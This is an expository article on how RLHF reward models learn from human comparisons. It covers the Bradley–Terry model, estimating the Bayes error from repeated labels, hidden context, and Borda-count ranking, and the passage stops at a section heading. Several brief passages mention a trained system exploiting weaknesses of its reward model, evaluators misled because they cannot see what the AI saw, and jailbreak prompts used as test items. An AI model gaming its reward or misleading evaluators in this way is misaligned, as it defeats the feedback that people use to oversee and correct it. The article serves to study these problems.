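# Estimating the irreducible ambiguity in human feedback before trusting a reward model

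## What a reward model learns from human comparisons, and what can be missing from them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements, for tasks where nobody can write down a formula for doing well. Evaluators compare the system's outputs and pick the better ones. Engineers fit a second model, the reward model, to those choices so that it can score outputs no person has looked at. They then train the original system to produce outputs with high scores.

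The designers want the scores to represent some target, such as how helpful an answer is or whether a piece of software works. Evaluators provide only choices, which may not determine the target, and collecting more of them solves only part of this problem. A developer would want to know how much ambiguity will remain before training anything on the scores, because a system trained to score well tends to produce outputs whose scores don't match the target.

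The method in its present form dates from *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), in which people watched pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, and said which they preferred. Early uses were simulated robots and Atari games. OpenAI later applied the method to language models, and it became widely known with ChatGPT. It is now one of several training stages. Lambert (2025) writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it mostly handles the style of answers and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, while a newer kind of training handles tasks with checkable answers. Many new projects also use an AI model to make the comparisons, since human comparisons are slow and expensive.

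### From comparisons to scores

A preference pair is a prompt with two outputs, and an evaluator picks the better output. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives a real example from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements of various chatbots. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking recent sources, since political positions change. The evaluator preferred the second answer, but the label would be the same whether the reason was that it was correct, that it was longer, or that it included a caution.

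Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how OpenAI collected human comparisons for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, chosen with a screening test, and gave them detailed written instructions. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine outputs, which gives between six and 36 pairs. Customers had written most of the prompts, so the contractors had to infer what a stranger wanted and skip prompts where this was very unclear. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that a contractor's reading of a prompt could differ from what its writer meant.

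Some information from evaluators is lost before the reward model is trained. In the 2017 experiments, evaluators could mark two clips as impossible to compare, and the researchers left those pairs out of the database. Chatbot evaluators often grade how strongly they prefer one answer (one early project used an eight-step scale), but Lambert notes that developers have commonly kept only which answer was preferred. That choice is also only relative, so one output can be preferred even when both are wrong.

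Engineers usually build the reward model by replacing a language model's output layer with a small component, so that the model gives a single number for a prompt and an output. They adjust this model until the outputs that evaluators chose tend to get higher numbers than the rejected ones.

Once the reward model is trained, its scores replace human judgments. Ouyang and colleagues fitted their reward model to human rankings for about 33,000 prompts. In the last stage they used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels. The system wrote an answer, the reward model scored it, and a learning algorithm adjusted the system to make high-scoring answers more likely. The researchers also added a penalty for drifting too far from the system's earlier behaviour. Liu and colleagues explain that without such a penalty, the system may exploit weaknesses of the reward model instead of getting better at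 the task. Other methods skip the separate reward model and adjust the system directly on preference pairs, but they also lack any information missing from the comparisons. The best known of these methods, direct preference optimization, makes the same assumption as the usual reward model about how choices relate to rewards, though some of the others relax that assumption.

### The Bradley–Terry model

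That assumption is a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model. Each output has a reward r, and the probability that an evaluator prefers A to B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If A has reward 2 and B has reward 1, the difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so evaluators should choose A about 73 times in 100. The probability is 0.5 when the rewards are equal and about 0.95 when A's reward is higher by 3. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* compares the rewards to Elo points in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate who will win.

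Fitting a reward model means using the formula in reverse, to infer rewards from choices. For each pair, engineers compute a loss, −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is small when the chosen output scores much higher than the rejected one and large when it scores lower. They then adjust the model to reduce the average loss. For a single pair on which three in four evaluators choose A over B, the average loss is lowest when σ of the score difference is 0.75, which puts A ahead of B by ln 3, or about 1.10. Unanimous choices produce the most confident scores, because widening the gap always lowers the loss and so no finite gap fits best. Only a penalty on large scores, an early stop to training or the influence of other pairs keeps the gap bounded.

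The figure of 0.75 is a soft label, written η, which gives the probability that an evaluator drawn at random prefers the first output of the pair. The best prediction for this pair is always the first output, which will be wrong a quarter of the time. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate any predictor can reach on given labels from given inputs. With two options, it equals the average over all pairs of the smaller of η and 1 − η. *Is the performance of my deep network too good to be true?* (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2022) uses this definition for classification in general. Applying it to preference data is a small extension that treats "first output preferred" and "second output preferred" as the two classes.

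A target is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would single it out. Even at its best, the Bradley–Terry model falls slightly short of this. Adding 100 to every reward leaves all differences, and therefore all choice probabilities, unchanged, so no number of comparisons could show which version is the true one. This ambiguity is harmless because both versions rank every pair of outputs alike. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that answers written by their contractors averaged zero. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) makes the general point that several reward functions may fit equally well even with infinite data, and that this does harm only if they lead to different outcomes in the application.

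### Uncertainty that more data removes, and uncertainty that it does not

Statisticians have long divided uncertainty into a reducible part, usually called epistemic, and an irreducible part, usually called aleatoric. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference by comparing the question of whether a coin will land heads or tails with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person may be at fifty-fifty on both, but they can look the word up in a dictionary (it means head), while no amount of study will tell them how the coin will land.

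A reward model has plenty of epistemic uncertainty because it is trained on a limited number of comparisons. On an unfamiliar topic, its scores may be far off in ways that a few thousand more comparisons would correct. *RewardUQ* (2026) points out that standard reward models output a single score with no indication of how far to trust it. The uncertainty from wavering evaluators is more like that of a coin toss. If people really do choose at random between two equally good answers, the preference probability η stays at 0.5 however many of them a developer asks.

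The border between reducible and irreducible uncertainty moves, though. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two groups of points that overlap when plotted along one measurement, so nobody can tell which group a point in the overlap belongs to. Adding a second measurement separates the groups, so the apparent randomness came from a missing input. Changing how people work can have a similar effect. *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (2023) gives the example of variation between annotators, which researchers often classify as irreducible although better guidelines can reduce it.

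Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, takes this further and proves that two parts are too few. In the proof's example, a fair coin toss sets a hidden bit to 0 or 1. Every label at the training site is a fresh coin flip unrelated to that bit, while every label at a second site equals it. A learner can collect as many labels as it likes from the training site and must then predict a label at the second. However many training labels it collects, it learns nothing about the hidden bit, though a single label from the second site would reveal it. The learner's uncertainty is a lack of knowledge, since anyone who knew the bit would have none, yet more data from the training site never reduces it. Young therefore separates uncertainty into chance, uncertainty that more data of the same kind removes, and uncertainty that only data from a different source removes. Calling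 uncertainty "irreducible" is incomplete without stating which data and which inputs are held fixed.

### Judging a repair by its invoice

Suppose two heating engineers have repaired identical boilers with the same fault. Invoice A lists a new pump and two hours of labour, for $400. Invoice B lists one hour spent cleaning and resealing the old pump, for $150. Evaluators see only the invoices and have to say which repair was better. The people collecting the judgements want to know which boiler got the sounder repair, but the answers can fail to show this in at least three different ways.

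Evaluators may choose inconsistently even when what they want hasn't changed. Someone might pick A on Monday, then pick B when the same two invoices come up in a shuffled pile a week later, because the case is close and attention wanders. Over many repetitions, the person might pick A at a steady rate, say three times in four, but no single choice can be predicted with certainty.

Evaluators may also want different things. A family with a small child wants heating that will last the winter, while a landlord about to sell the flat wants the smaller bill. Each gives the same answer every time, but if families outnumber landlords by three to one, the soft label is again 0.75, and the reward model learns the same gap of 1.10 as it would from a single population of waverers. The developer can distinguish the two cases only by adding information. With a note of who is choosing, a predictor could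 get every label right, and the Bayes error on this pair would fall from 0.25 to zero, but the same note would not reduce the error for waverers. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an evaluator's choice but is not an input to the reward model. Even a developer who knows who chose what must still decide what to estimate. Liu and colleagues ask whether it should be an average over everyone, a separate reward for each group or each person, or some compromise.

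All the evaluators may also lack the same fact. Suppose the engineer behind invoice A never fitted the new pump. Every evaluator wants a boiler that works, reads both invoices carefully, and picks A, then picks it again a week later. The soft label is 1, the Bayes error is zero, and a reward model could predict every choice perfectly while scoring only how good an invoice looks. More evaluators or invoices would not help, but a quick inspection of the boiler could reveal the missing pump. Young's hidden bit example has the same problem, but it is harder to notice here because the evaluators agree completely, whereas the useless labels in Young's example look random.

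Inconsistent choices and differing aims both produce disagreement among evaluators, but a fact that all of them lack may not. Sometimes it does. If half the evaluators suspect heating engineers of padding their bills and half do not, they will disagree about what happened inside the boiler, and in the comparison data this will look just like a difference in taste. But nobody can count on such disagreement to reveal that a fact is missing. People who evaluate AI systems commonly lack relevant facts too. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, point to users who give ChatGPT's answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down without having seen the web pages it drew on.

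### Three views of the ambiguity

On one view, the ambiguity is noise in people's choices. Its size is then the Bayes error, which we should be able to estimate by collecting repeated labels on the same pairs. A reward model whose error rate is close to that limit would have learned nearly everything it can from the labels.

Siththaranjan and colleagues argue instead that much apparent noise comes from hidden context, such as who the evaluator was or which instructions they were following. A developer who averages over this context settles a conflict between people or aims, perhaps without noticing it.

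Lang and colleagues argue that the problem can lie in what evaluators see, in which case no amount of feedback will distinguish some targets. Low disagreement is then not reassuring, because evaluators with the same blind spot will tend to agree.

These views differ on four questions. Can anyone reliably estimate the Bayes error on real data, where most pairs have only one or two labels? How much of the disagreement among evaluators comes from carelessness, how much from differing aims, and how much from unclear tasks? Can a developer learn from feedback about something the evaluators never saw, provided the developer knows what they believed had happened? And does the remaining ambiguity change what a trained system does, or is it as harmless as adding 100 to every score?

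## The view that ambiguity is noise, measured by the Bayes error of repeated labels

Suppose a reward model agrees with new human labels on 72% of preference pairs. Its developers could train a larger model, collect more comparisons or clean the ones they have. If the Bayes error of the labels is 27%, no predictor can exceed 73% agreement, and almost all of that effort would be wasted. If it is 16%, agreement could rise by up to 12 points. On the view that ambiguity is noise, developers should estimate the Bayes error before starting any of this work.

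Such a limit has also been useful outside preference learning. Ishida and colleagues collected many labels for each image in a clothing test set and estimated that even the best predictor would get 3.48% of labels wrong when separating shirts, coats and dresses from everything else. A fairly ordinary neural network already had an error of 3.85%, so a much better one could gain less than 0.4 points. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (Kitch and Shah, 2026) studied how hotel guests combine their ratings of rooms, location and other features into an overall score. Its method cut the avoidable part of the error by up to 69% compared with linear regression, but this gain was modest relative to the noise in the ratings. The limit can also help detect overfitting, since a model that beats it may have been tuned to the test set.

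One way to estimate the Bayes error is to train the best predictor possible and hope its error comes close. Repeated labels make this training unnecessary. Ishida and colleagues reason that estimating the Bayes error, a single number, should be easier than learning what to predict for every possible input.

### From soft labels to a ceiling

On a pair with soft label η, naming the first output is wrong with probability 1 − η and naming the second is wrong with probability η. No predictor can do better than name the likelier choice on every pair, which gives the average from the previous section:

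Bayes error = E[min(η, 1 − η)]

If half the pairs have η = 0.9 and the other half have η = 0.6, the Bayes error is the average of 0.1 and 0.4, which is 0.25.

The estimator that Ishida and colleagues propose takes the same average over a sample of n items:

estimate = (1/n) × Σ min(ηᵢ, 1 − ηᵢ)

With exact soft labels, this estimate is unbiased, or right on average over repeated samples. Every term lies between 0 and 0.5, so with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate from n items is within √(ln(2/δ) / 8n) of the truth. At 95% confidence, that is 2.1 percentage points for 1,000 items and 0.7 points for 10,000. The calculation uses only the labels, so a company could publish vote counts and let others check its ceiling without releasing its customers' prompts.

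The Bayes error limits accuracy on preference pairs as it does in other classification tasks, but a reward model may be unable to reach that limit. It gives each output a single score, so it can't represent the cycles that majority preferences sometimes contain. If one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A, any set of scores must go against the majority on at least one of the three pairs. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had groups of five professional designers compare four AI-generated graphics for each prompt. The majority choices contained a cycle on between 6% and 15% of prompts, depending on the criterion. Some of these cycles probably arose by chance because each group had only five voters, but any real ones would prevent a reward model from reaching the limit.

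### Few labels make evaluators look too predictable

Developers can't observe η directly, but they can estimate it by asking m evaluators about a pair and taking the share who prefer the first output. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) includes a proof that this share equals η on average, with variance η(1 − η)/m, provided that each label comes from an evaluator drawn independently from the same population. The smaller of the share and its complement, however, is a biased estimate of the Bayes error.

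Suppose η is 0.7 and three evaluators vote. They all agree with probability 0.7³ + 0.3³ = 0.37, and the estimated error for the pair is then zero. Otherwise they split two to one, and the estimate is 1/3. The expected estimate is therefore 0.63 × 1/3 = 0.21, although the true value is 0.30. With only one label per pair, there can be no disagreement, so the estimate is always zero, even if the evaluators choose at random.

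The estimate is always biased downward because the estimator takes the winner of a vote among a few evaluators to be the side most evaluators favour. When the wrong side wins, the estimator counts the smaller share of votes as errors when it should have counted the larger. Ishida and colleagues show that the bias disappears if the true majority choice for each item is supplied, but for preference pairs that choice is usually what the developers are trying to learn.

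The following expected estimates come directly from the binomial distribution:

| True η | True error | 1 label | 3 labels | 5 labels | 10 labels | 50 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.098 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.254 | 0.288 | 0.300 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.313 | 0.377 | 0.444 |

Adding pairs does not reduce this bias. A developer who uses 30,000 labels on 10,000 pairs, three to a pair, gets a precise estimate that is much too low. Using the same number of labels on 600 pairs, 50 to a pair, leaves a sampling error of up to 2.8 points at 95% confidence but removes nearly all the bias except on the closest pairs. For training, developers usually want the opposite, because a new pair tends to be more useful than another label on an old one.

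Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration*, worked out how large the bias can be. On a pair with soft label η, the expected shortfall is never more than the smaller of these two quantities:

η(1 − η) / (m × |2η − 1|) and √(π / 2m)

When η = 0.7, the first quantity is smaller. It is 0.175 with three labels (the actual shortfall is 0.09) and about 0.01 with 50. When η = 0.5, the first quantity is infinite, so only the second applies. The second shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, so halving it takes four times as many labels. Close pairs therefore need many more labels than clear-cut ones.

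Their worked example is a test set of 10,000 images, sorted into animals and everything else, with about 50 labels per image. They calculate that the earlier bound from Ishida and colleagues allowed a bias of up to 0.557, which is uninformative because a Bayes error can't exceed 0.5. (One printed version of that bound has an extra factor of two and gives 0.415, which is hardly better.) The new bound is 0.00276, about 200 times tighter than 0.557.

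The guarantee would be weaker for preference data. The figure of 0.00276 relies on knowing that the true Bayes error is at most 0.05%, the error rate of a strong image classifier on this task. People rarely disagree about whether a picture shows an animal. If the Bayes error might be as high as 27%, the same formula allows a bias of 0.14 with 50 labels per pair and more than 0.5 with three. These are worst-case bounds, and in the table the actual bias with 50 labels is never more than about 0.056. So 50 labels per pair would be good enough for many purposes, if there were funding to collect them.

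Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, measured the effect on real labels from GoEmotions, a dataset in which an average of 3.41 evaluators per text mark the emotions it expresses. Averaged over the emotions, the simple estimator gave a lowest possible error of 2.7%. A correction for the small number of votes raised this to 3.7%, and a correction that assumes less about the data raised it to 11.2%. The simple estimate was the lowest, as the theory predicts, but the gap between the two corrected estimates shows that no correction fully makes up for missing votes.

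### What a disagreement rate implies

Many projects publish only how often two evaluators agree. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) cites earlier work that found 73% agreement between evaluators on general instruction tasks. That gives a disagreement rate d of 0.27, which is enough to bound the Bayes error.

Two evaluators drawn independently choose differently on a pair with probability 2η(1 − η). Writing a for min(η, 1 − η), this equals 2a(1 − a), and d is its average over all pairs. Since a is at most 1/2, the factor 2(1 − a) is at least 1. So 2a(1 − a) is at least a on every pair, and d is at least the Bayes error. For the other limit, note that the curve 2a(1 − a) bends downwards, so its average can't exceed its value at the average a. If B is the Bayes error, then d ≤ 2B(1 − B). Solving for B gives:

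(1 − √(1 − 2d)) / 2 ≤ B ≤ d

This is the Cover–Hart inequality of 1967. Cover and Hart studied a rule that labels a new item by copying the label of the most similar known item. With unlimited examples, the most similar item is practically identical, so the rule fails exactly as often as two labels for the same item differ. Devroye (1981), in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*, gave a short proof that covers every distribution of the data. When two evaluators judge the same pair, unlimited examples are unnecessary because the "neighbour" is the pair itself. Reading their disagreement rate this way applies the inequality and is not a published result about preference data.

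For d = 0.27, the Bayes error is at least (1 − √0.46)/2, or 16%, and at most 27%. The best possible accuracy is therefore between 73% and 84%.

The Bayes error is at the low end, 16%, if every pair is equally contested, with evaluators split 84% to 16%. It is at the high end, 27%, if evaluators split evenly on 54% of the pairs and are unanimous on the rest. In that case, more than half the labels carry no information about which output people prefer. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives a real example of each of these two kinds of pair, with 22 evaluators splitting 11–11 over one pair of summaries and agreeing unanimously on another. A dataset made up mostly of such pairs would be near the high end.

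A trained model can lower the upper limit of the range. Its error rate on new labels can't be lower than the Bayes error, so if a reward model predicts 78% of them correctly, the Bayes error is at most 22%, sampling error aside. The estimator from the previous section can't raise the lower limit when labels are scarce. With two or three labels per pair, its expected value is exactly d/2, which here is 13.5%. This is below the lower Cover–Hart limit for any disagreement rate above zero, so a developer with so few labels should report the range instead.

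### Predicting one evaluator and predicting the majority

A model can agree with human evaluators more than they agree with each other, so their agreement rate is not a ceiling on its performance, though people often treat it as one. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, simulated two evaluators who labelled items at random, with probabilities that depended on one measurement. They trained a simple model on 1,000 of these labels, tested it on 100 new items, and repeated this 100 times. On F1, a common accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, the model averaged 0.67 against the evaluators, who averaged 0.58 against each other. The model scored higher because it always gave the likelier label, while the evaluators' labels varied independently.

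The same thing happens on a preference pair with η = 0.7. Two evaluators agree 58% of the time, but a predictor that always names the favourite matches a single evaluator 70% of the time. Its accuracy rises to 78% against the majority vote of three evaluators, 84% against that of five, and 100% against the majority of the whole population. An accuracy figure therefore means little until we know whose choice the model had to predict. Inoshita makes the same point by separating the limit for predicting a random evaluator from the limit for predicting a majority vote.

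The Bayes error concerns agreement with a single evaluator drawn at random, so a reward model can come close to that limit and still often disagree with the majority. On a pair with η = 0.52, choosing the less popular output lowers expected accuracy only from 52% to 48%. If a quarter of all pairs were like this, and the reward model got all of them wrong and every other pair right, it would be only one point below the ceiling but would disagree with the population's majority on 25% of pairs.

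Votes from other evaluators can also bound the best possible accuracy. In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022), ten people judged which of two sentences was more probable, and the researchers predicted each person's choices from the majority vote of the other nine. The best possible predictor must do at least as well as the majority vote, so the majority vote's accuracy is a lower bound on the ceiling. For ordinary sentences paired at random, none of the nine language models tested did significantly worse than this bound.

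### Estimates on real preference data

No published study appears to report a Bayes error, under that name, for human comparisons of language-model outputs. In preference learning, *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the term for a different quantity, the lowest possible chance of misjudging whether a particular label has been flipped. Some of the data needed for an estimate do exist, but *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses them to train reward models, in experiments with soft labels built from repeated annotations of public preference datasets.

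The design data from Zhu and colleagues come closest to providing an estimate. Five designers judged each of 4,320 pairs of images. They were unanimous on 17.3% of pairs, split 4–1 on 36.1% and split 3–2 on 46.6%. The average share of votes on the winning side was 0.741, which Zhu and colleagues present as the ceiling for a model that imitates a single designer. Subtracting this share from one gives 25.9%, the same value as the simple Bayes error estimator.

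With only five votes per pair, that estimate is too low. If five designers tossed coins, the binomial distribution gives an average winning share of 0.6875, not the 0.625 that Zhu and colleagues report. The same method would therefore give a Bayes error of 31% for completely unpredictable designers. A better calculation uses the published vote splits, in which two designers chosen at random disagree on 42.4% of pairs. This gives Cover–Hart limits on the Bayes error of 30.5% and 42.4%.

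Zhu and colleagues describe 0.741 as one designer's agreement with the majority of the other four, but their formula includes each designer's own vote in the majority. Predicting each designer only from the other four, with a coin toss for ties, lowers the upper limit on the error slightly, to 39.8%. The best possible accuracy for predicting one designer is therefore between about 60% and 70%, clearly below 74%. Zhu and colleagues compare the 61.1% accuracy of the small model they trained with 74.1%, but the model was meant to predict the majority of all five designers, which has a different ceiling.

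### Independent draws from one population

All these results rest on assumptions about how the labels were collected. The sampled pairs have to resemble those the reward model will score in use, because too many easy pairs make the estimated Bayes error too low. Evaluators have to pick one of the two outputs, or the developers have to decide how to handle ties. The votes also have to reflect what evaluators would choose in the setting that matters, since distorted soft labels can ruin the estimate.

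The most demanding assumption is that the labels on each pair are independent draws from one population. Asking the same person three times violates it. In the boiler example, a family asked three times would choose the sounder repair every time, and the estimated error for that pair would be zero, even though one household in four is a landlord who would choose the cheaper repair. Using the same few evaluators on every pair causes a milder form of the problem. In one of the two groups that Zhu and colleagues recruited, the two members who disagreed most included the same designer on all five criteria. Replacing that person could have changed the ceiling for the whole group. Inoshita accordingly defines the ceiling relative to a particular set of evaluators, their instructions, the context they see and the available labels.

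Checking whether evaluators form a single population requires data that record who gave each label, and such data are scarce. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, examined four preference datasets and could use only two. PRISM has one participant per conversation, so no two people rate the same item, and HelpSteer2 contains only combined scores, with no record of who gave them. In MultiPref, which was usable, two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 comparisons. The crowdworkers agreed with each other, and so did the experts, on 2,885 comparisons. On 9.2% of these, the two groups chose opposite winners. Pooling the four votes on such an item gives a 2–2 split, which the estimator treats as a coin toss. If the groups do differ, a predictor given each evaluator's group could get all of those labels right.

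That 9.2% doesn't show whether crowdworkers and experts differ, because four people from a single population can also split two against two by chance. Leaving ties aside, if every pair had η = 0.7 in a single population, the two groups would choose opposite winners on about 26% of the items where each group was unanimous. A fairer test would use all the items on which the four votes split evenly. In a single population, both crowdworkers should be on one side and both experts on the other in a third of these items, so a share well above a third would be evidence of two populations.

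## The view that disagreement reflects different people and different aims

People who hold this view accept how the Bayes error is calculated but object to calling it noise. For example, crowdworkers and experts may disagree only because they judge by different standards.

### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues write the value of an output as u(a, z), where a is the output and z is hidden context that the reward model does not receive. In their formal model, an evaluator always picks the output with the higher value and tosses a coin only if the two are equal. The soft label is then the share of contexts that favour the first output. If 60% of contexts favour that output, the label is 0.6 even if no evaluator is unsure.

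Hidden context may include the evaluator's identity and instructions, or a circumstance, such as the month, that affects what people want but does not appear in the data. Siththaranjan and colleagues also include momentary errors of judgement, which they represent as a random amount added to each value. Because this broad definition covers people who merely waver, finding hidden context in a dataset does not establish that people want different things.

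Their main example is a hypothetical chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. Its developers ask customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and prefer other content, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. Most users gain slightly, while low-income students lose advice they rely on to work out how to afford college.

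### Reward models rank outputs by Borda count

A reward model without access to the hidden context must give each output a single score that combines everyone's choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard training ranks outputs by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each output by the probability that a random evaluator prefers it to a random alternative. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly paired outputs, and a model flexible enough to give any output any score.

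The proof is short. Training has converged when no small change to any score would lower the loss. For output a, that happens when

Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ P(a preferred to b)

where both sums run over all the alternatives b. The right side is the Borda count times the number of alternatives, and the left side is the model's prediction of the same total. So the fitted scores get each output's overall rate of wins right, but not necessarily its rate against any particular opponent. Counting each output as tied with itself adds one half to both sides, which makes the left side the same increasing function of r(a) for every output. An output with a higher Borda count must therefore have a higher score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the equation back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

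*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, green second and blue third. The other three rank blue first, red second and green third. Red wins seven of its ten comparisons, blue wins six and green wins two, so Borda count puts red first, although a majority ranks blue first.

Solving the equation above for this example gives scores of about 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green. The reward model then predicts that 58% of people will choose red over blue, but only 40% do. If each pair comes up equally often, the Bayes error, which some use to set a ceiling on accuracy, is 27%, because people split 3–2 on two pairs and agree on the third. The fitted model's error is 33%. Scores that ranked blue first, then red, then green would reach 27%, so the gap isn't caused by a cycle of preferences. A developer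 who saw this gap might pay for more data or a larger model, but neither would close it.

The result also depends on which outputs people compare. Without green, which nobody likes best, blue would win. Halpern and colleagues point out that near-duplicates can shift the scores in the same way, and language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer. Evaluators can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If blue's three supporters pretended to prefer green to red, blue would win six comparisons, green five and red four.

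Cleaning the data can change the voting rule too. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority choice before training. This amounts to the Copeland rule, which ranks outputs by how many majority contests they win and would put blue first. *Differential Voting* (2026) argues more generally that different training losses implement different voting rules.

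### One 60/40 split from two populations

Suppose 60% of people slightly prefer output A, which is worth 1 to them, while B is worth 0. The other 40% strongly prefer B, which is worth 10 to them, while A is worth 0. Comparisons favour A by 60 to 40, but B has a much higher average utility, at 0.4 × 10 = 4 compared with 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for A.

No method could learn this from the comparisons. If B were worth only 1 to its supporters, the labels would not change, but A would have the higher average utility, 0.6 to 0.4. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove in general that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data. An algorithm can recover it in some cases, for example when the context adds the same kind of independent noise to every output. Fitting a model to numerical ratings would recover the average if one person's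 10 meant the same as another's.

The potential loss is large. Halpern and colleagues report that if people choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with every difference in value multiplied by a large sensitivity β, the best output can have an average value about β times that of the Borda winner. No rule that uses only one comparison per person can guarantee a factor much below β/2. Siththaranjan and colleagues do not conclude that average utility is always the better guide, since following the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

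As with the families and landlords choosing a boiler repair, anonymous labels from these people look just like labels from a population in which everybody is alike and chooses A 60% of the time:

| | 60% always choose A, 40% always choose B | Everyone chooses A 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Soft label | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Fitted gap between A and B | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Disagreement rate | 48% | 48% |
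| Bayes error, evaluator unknown | 40% | 40% |
| Bayes error, evaluator known | 0% | 40% |

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices reveal only the overall split. Their analysis also allows for people who have no preference but have to pick something. If 20% of people firmly preferred A and the other 80% tossed a coin, the split would again be 60/40. Any test that uses only such labels must be wrong at least half the time about one population or another. Telling these populations apart requires different data, such as repeated questions to the same people or an option to abstain.

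Knowing who the evaluator is can never raise the Bayes error. Let η(z) be the probability that evaluator z chooses output A, and let η be its average over evaluators. Knowing the evaluator changes the error on a pair from min(η, 1 − η) to the average of min(η(z), 1 − η(z)). The error falls only if some people lean towards one output and some towards the other. If 80% of evaluators toss a coin and the rest always choose A, it stays at 40%, because A is still a best guess for everyone.

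Real raters can differ in ways that don't affect their choices. In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) adjusted the scores of a reward model trained on PRISM to fit how each of 1,394 people used a 0–100 rating scale. This reduced the typical error in predicting their ratings by 8.58% compared with a single adjustment for everyone. Accuracy on pairs of answers stayed at 68.3%, because stretching or shifting one person's scale does not change which answer scores higher. Demographic data were a poor substitute for knowing who the rater was. Of six characteristics, only gender had an effect that survived correction for multiple tests, and it explained 1.8% of the variation in people's baseline ratings.

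A Bayes error of 40% is irreducible only for a given set of inputs. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that adding inputs tends to lower aleatoric uncertainty but raise epistemic uncertainty, because a model with more inputs needs more data. Aleatoric uncertainty also falls only on average, and can rise in individual cases. *JUCAL* (2026) gives the example of a property that seems almost certain not to sell until the inputs include the fact that it is a penthouse on Park Avenue, which moves the chance of a sale closer to 50%.

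### Predicting a range of scores

Developers often have no record of the context. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore proposed distributional preference learning, in which the reward model predicts a range of possible values for each output instead of a single score. One version predicts the mean and variance of a normal distribution. The categorical version assigns probabilities to a set of evenly spaced values. Both learn from ordinary comparisons. If people sometimes prefer an output and sometimes reject it in ways that its mean score can't explain, the model can fit the data better by widening that output's range.

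They summarise the result with a measure of explained variance:

r² = (variance of the mean scores across outputs) / (that variance + the average variance within outputs)

A value of 1 means that the outputs explain all the variation in value. A lower value leaves more for hidden context to explain.

In 2023 the researchers tested the method on a public dataset from Anthropic. Evaluators had judged half the comparisons by which answer was more helpful and half by which was more harmless. A reward model trained on all the comparisons has no information about which criterion the evaluator used, so the criterion was a hidden context that the researchers knew. They also collected jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. The first two columns of results below are for standard reward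 models.

| Training labels | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness | r², mean and variance | r², categorical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions of r² fell when the researchers mixed the two kinds of label, as they should. The predicted ranges were also useful, because scoring each answer at the 1st percentile of its range penalises answers that only some evaluators would accept. This cut the categorical version's rate of harmful preferences from 32.1% to 13.4% without reducing accuracy on helpfulness. It cut the mean-and-variance version's rate from 30.5% to 20.3%, but accuracy fell by two points. Without this adjustment, both versions had higher rates than the standard model's 25.1%.

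The experiment shows that r² can respond to a large, known conflict between two aims. A single value is harder to interpret, since the two versions gave 0.89 and 0.63 for the same helpfulness data. It is also impossible to tell from a low r² whether people have different aims or waver in their choices, because Siththaranjan and colleagues count both as hidden context and their models learn from anonymous choices.

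### What anchors add

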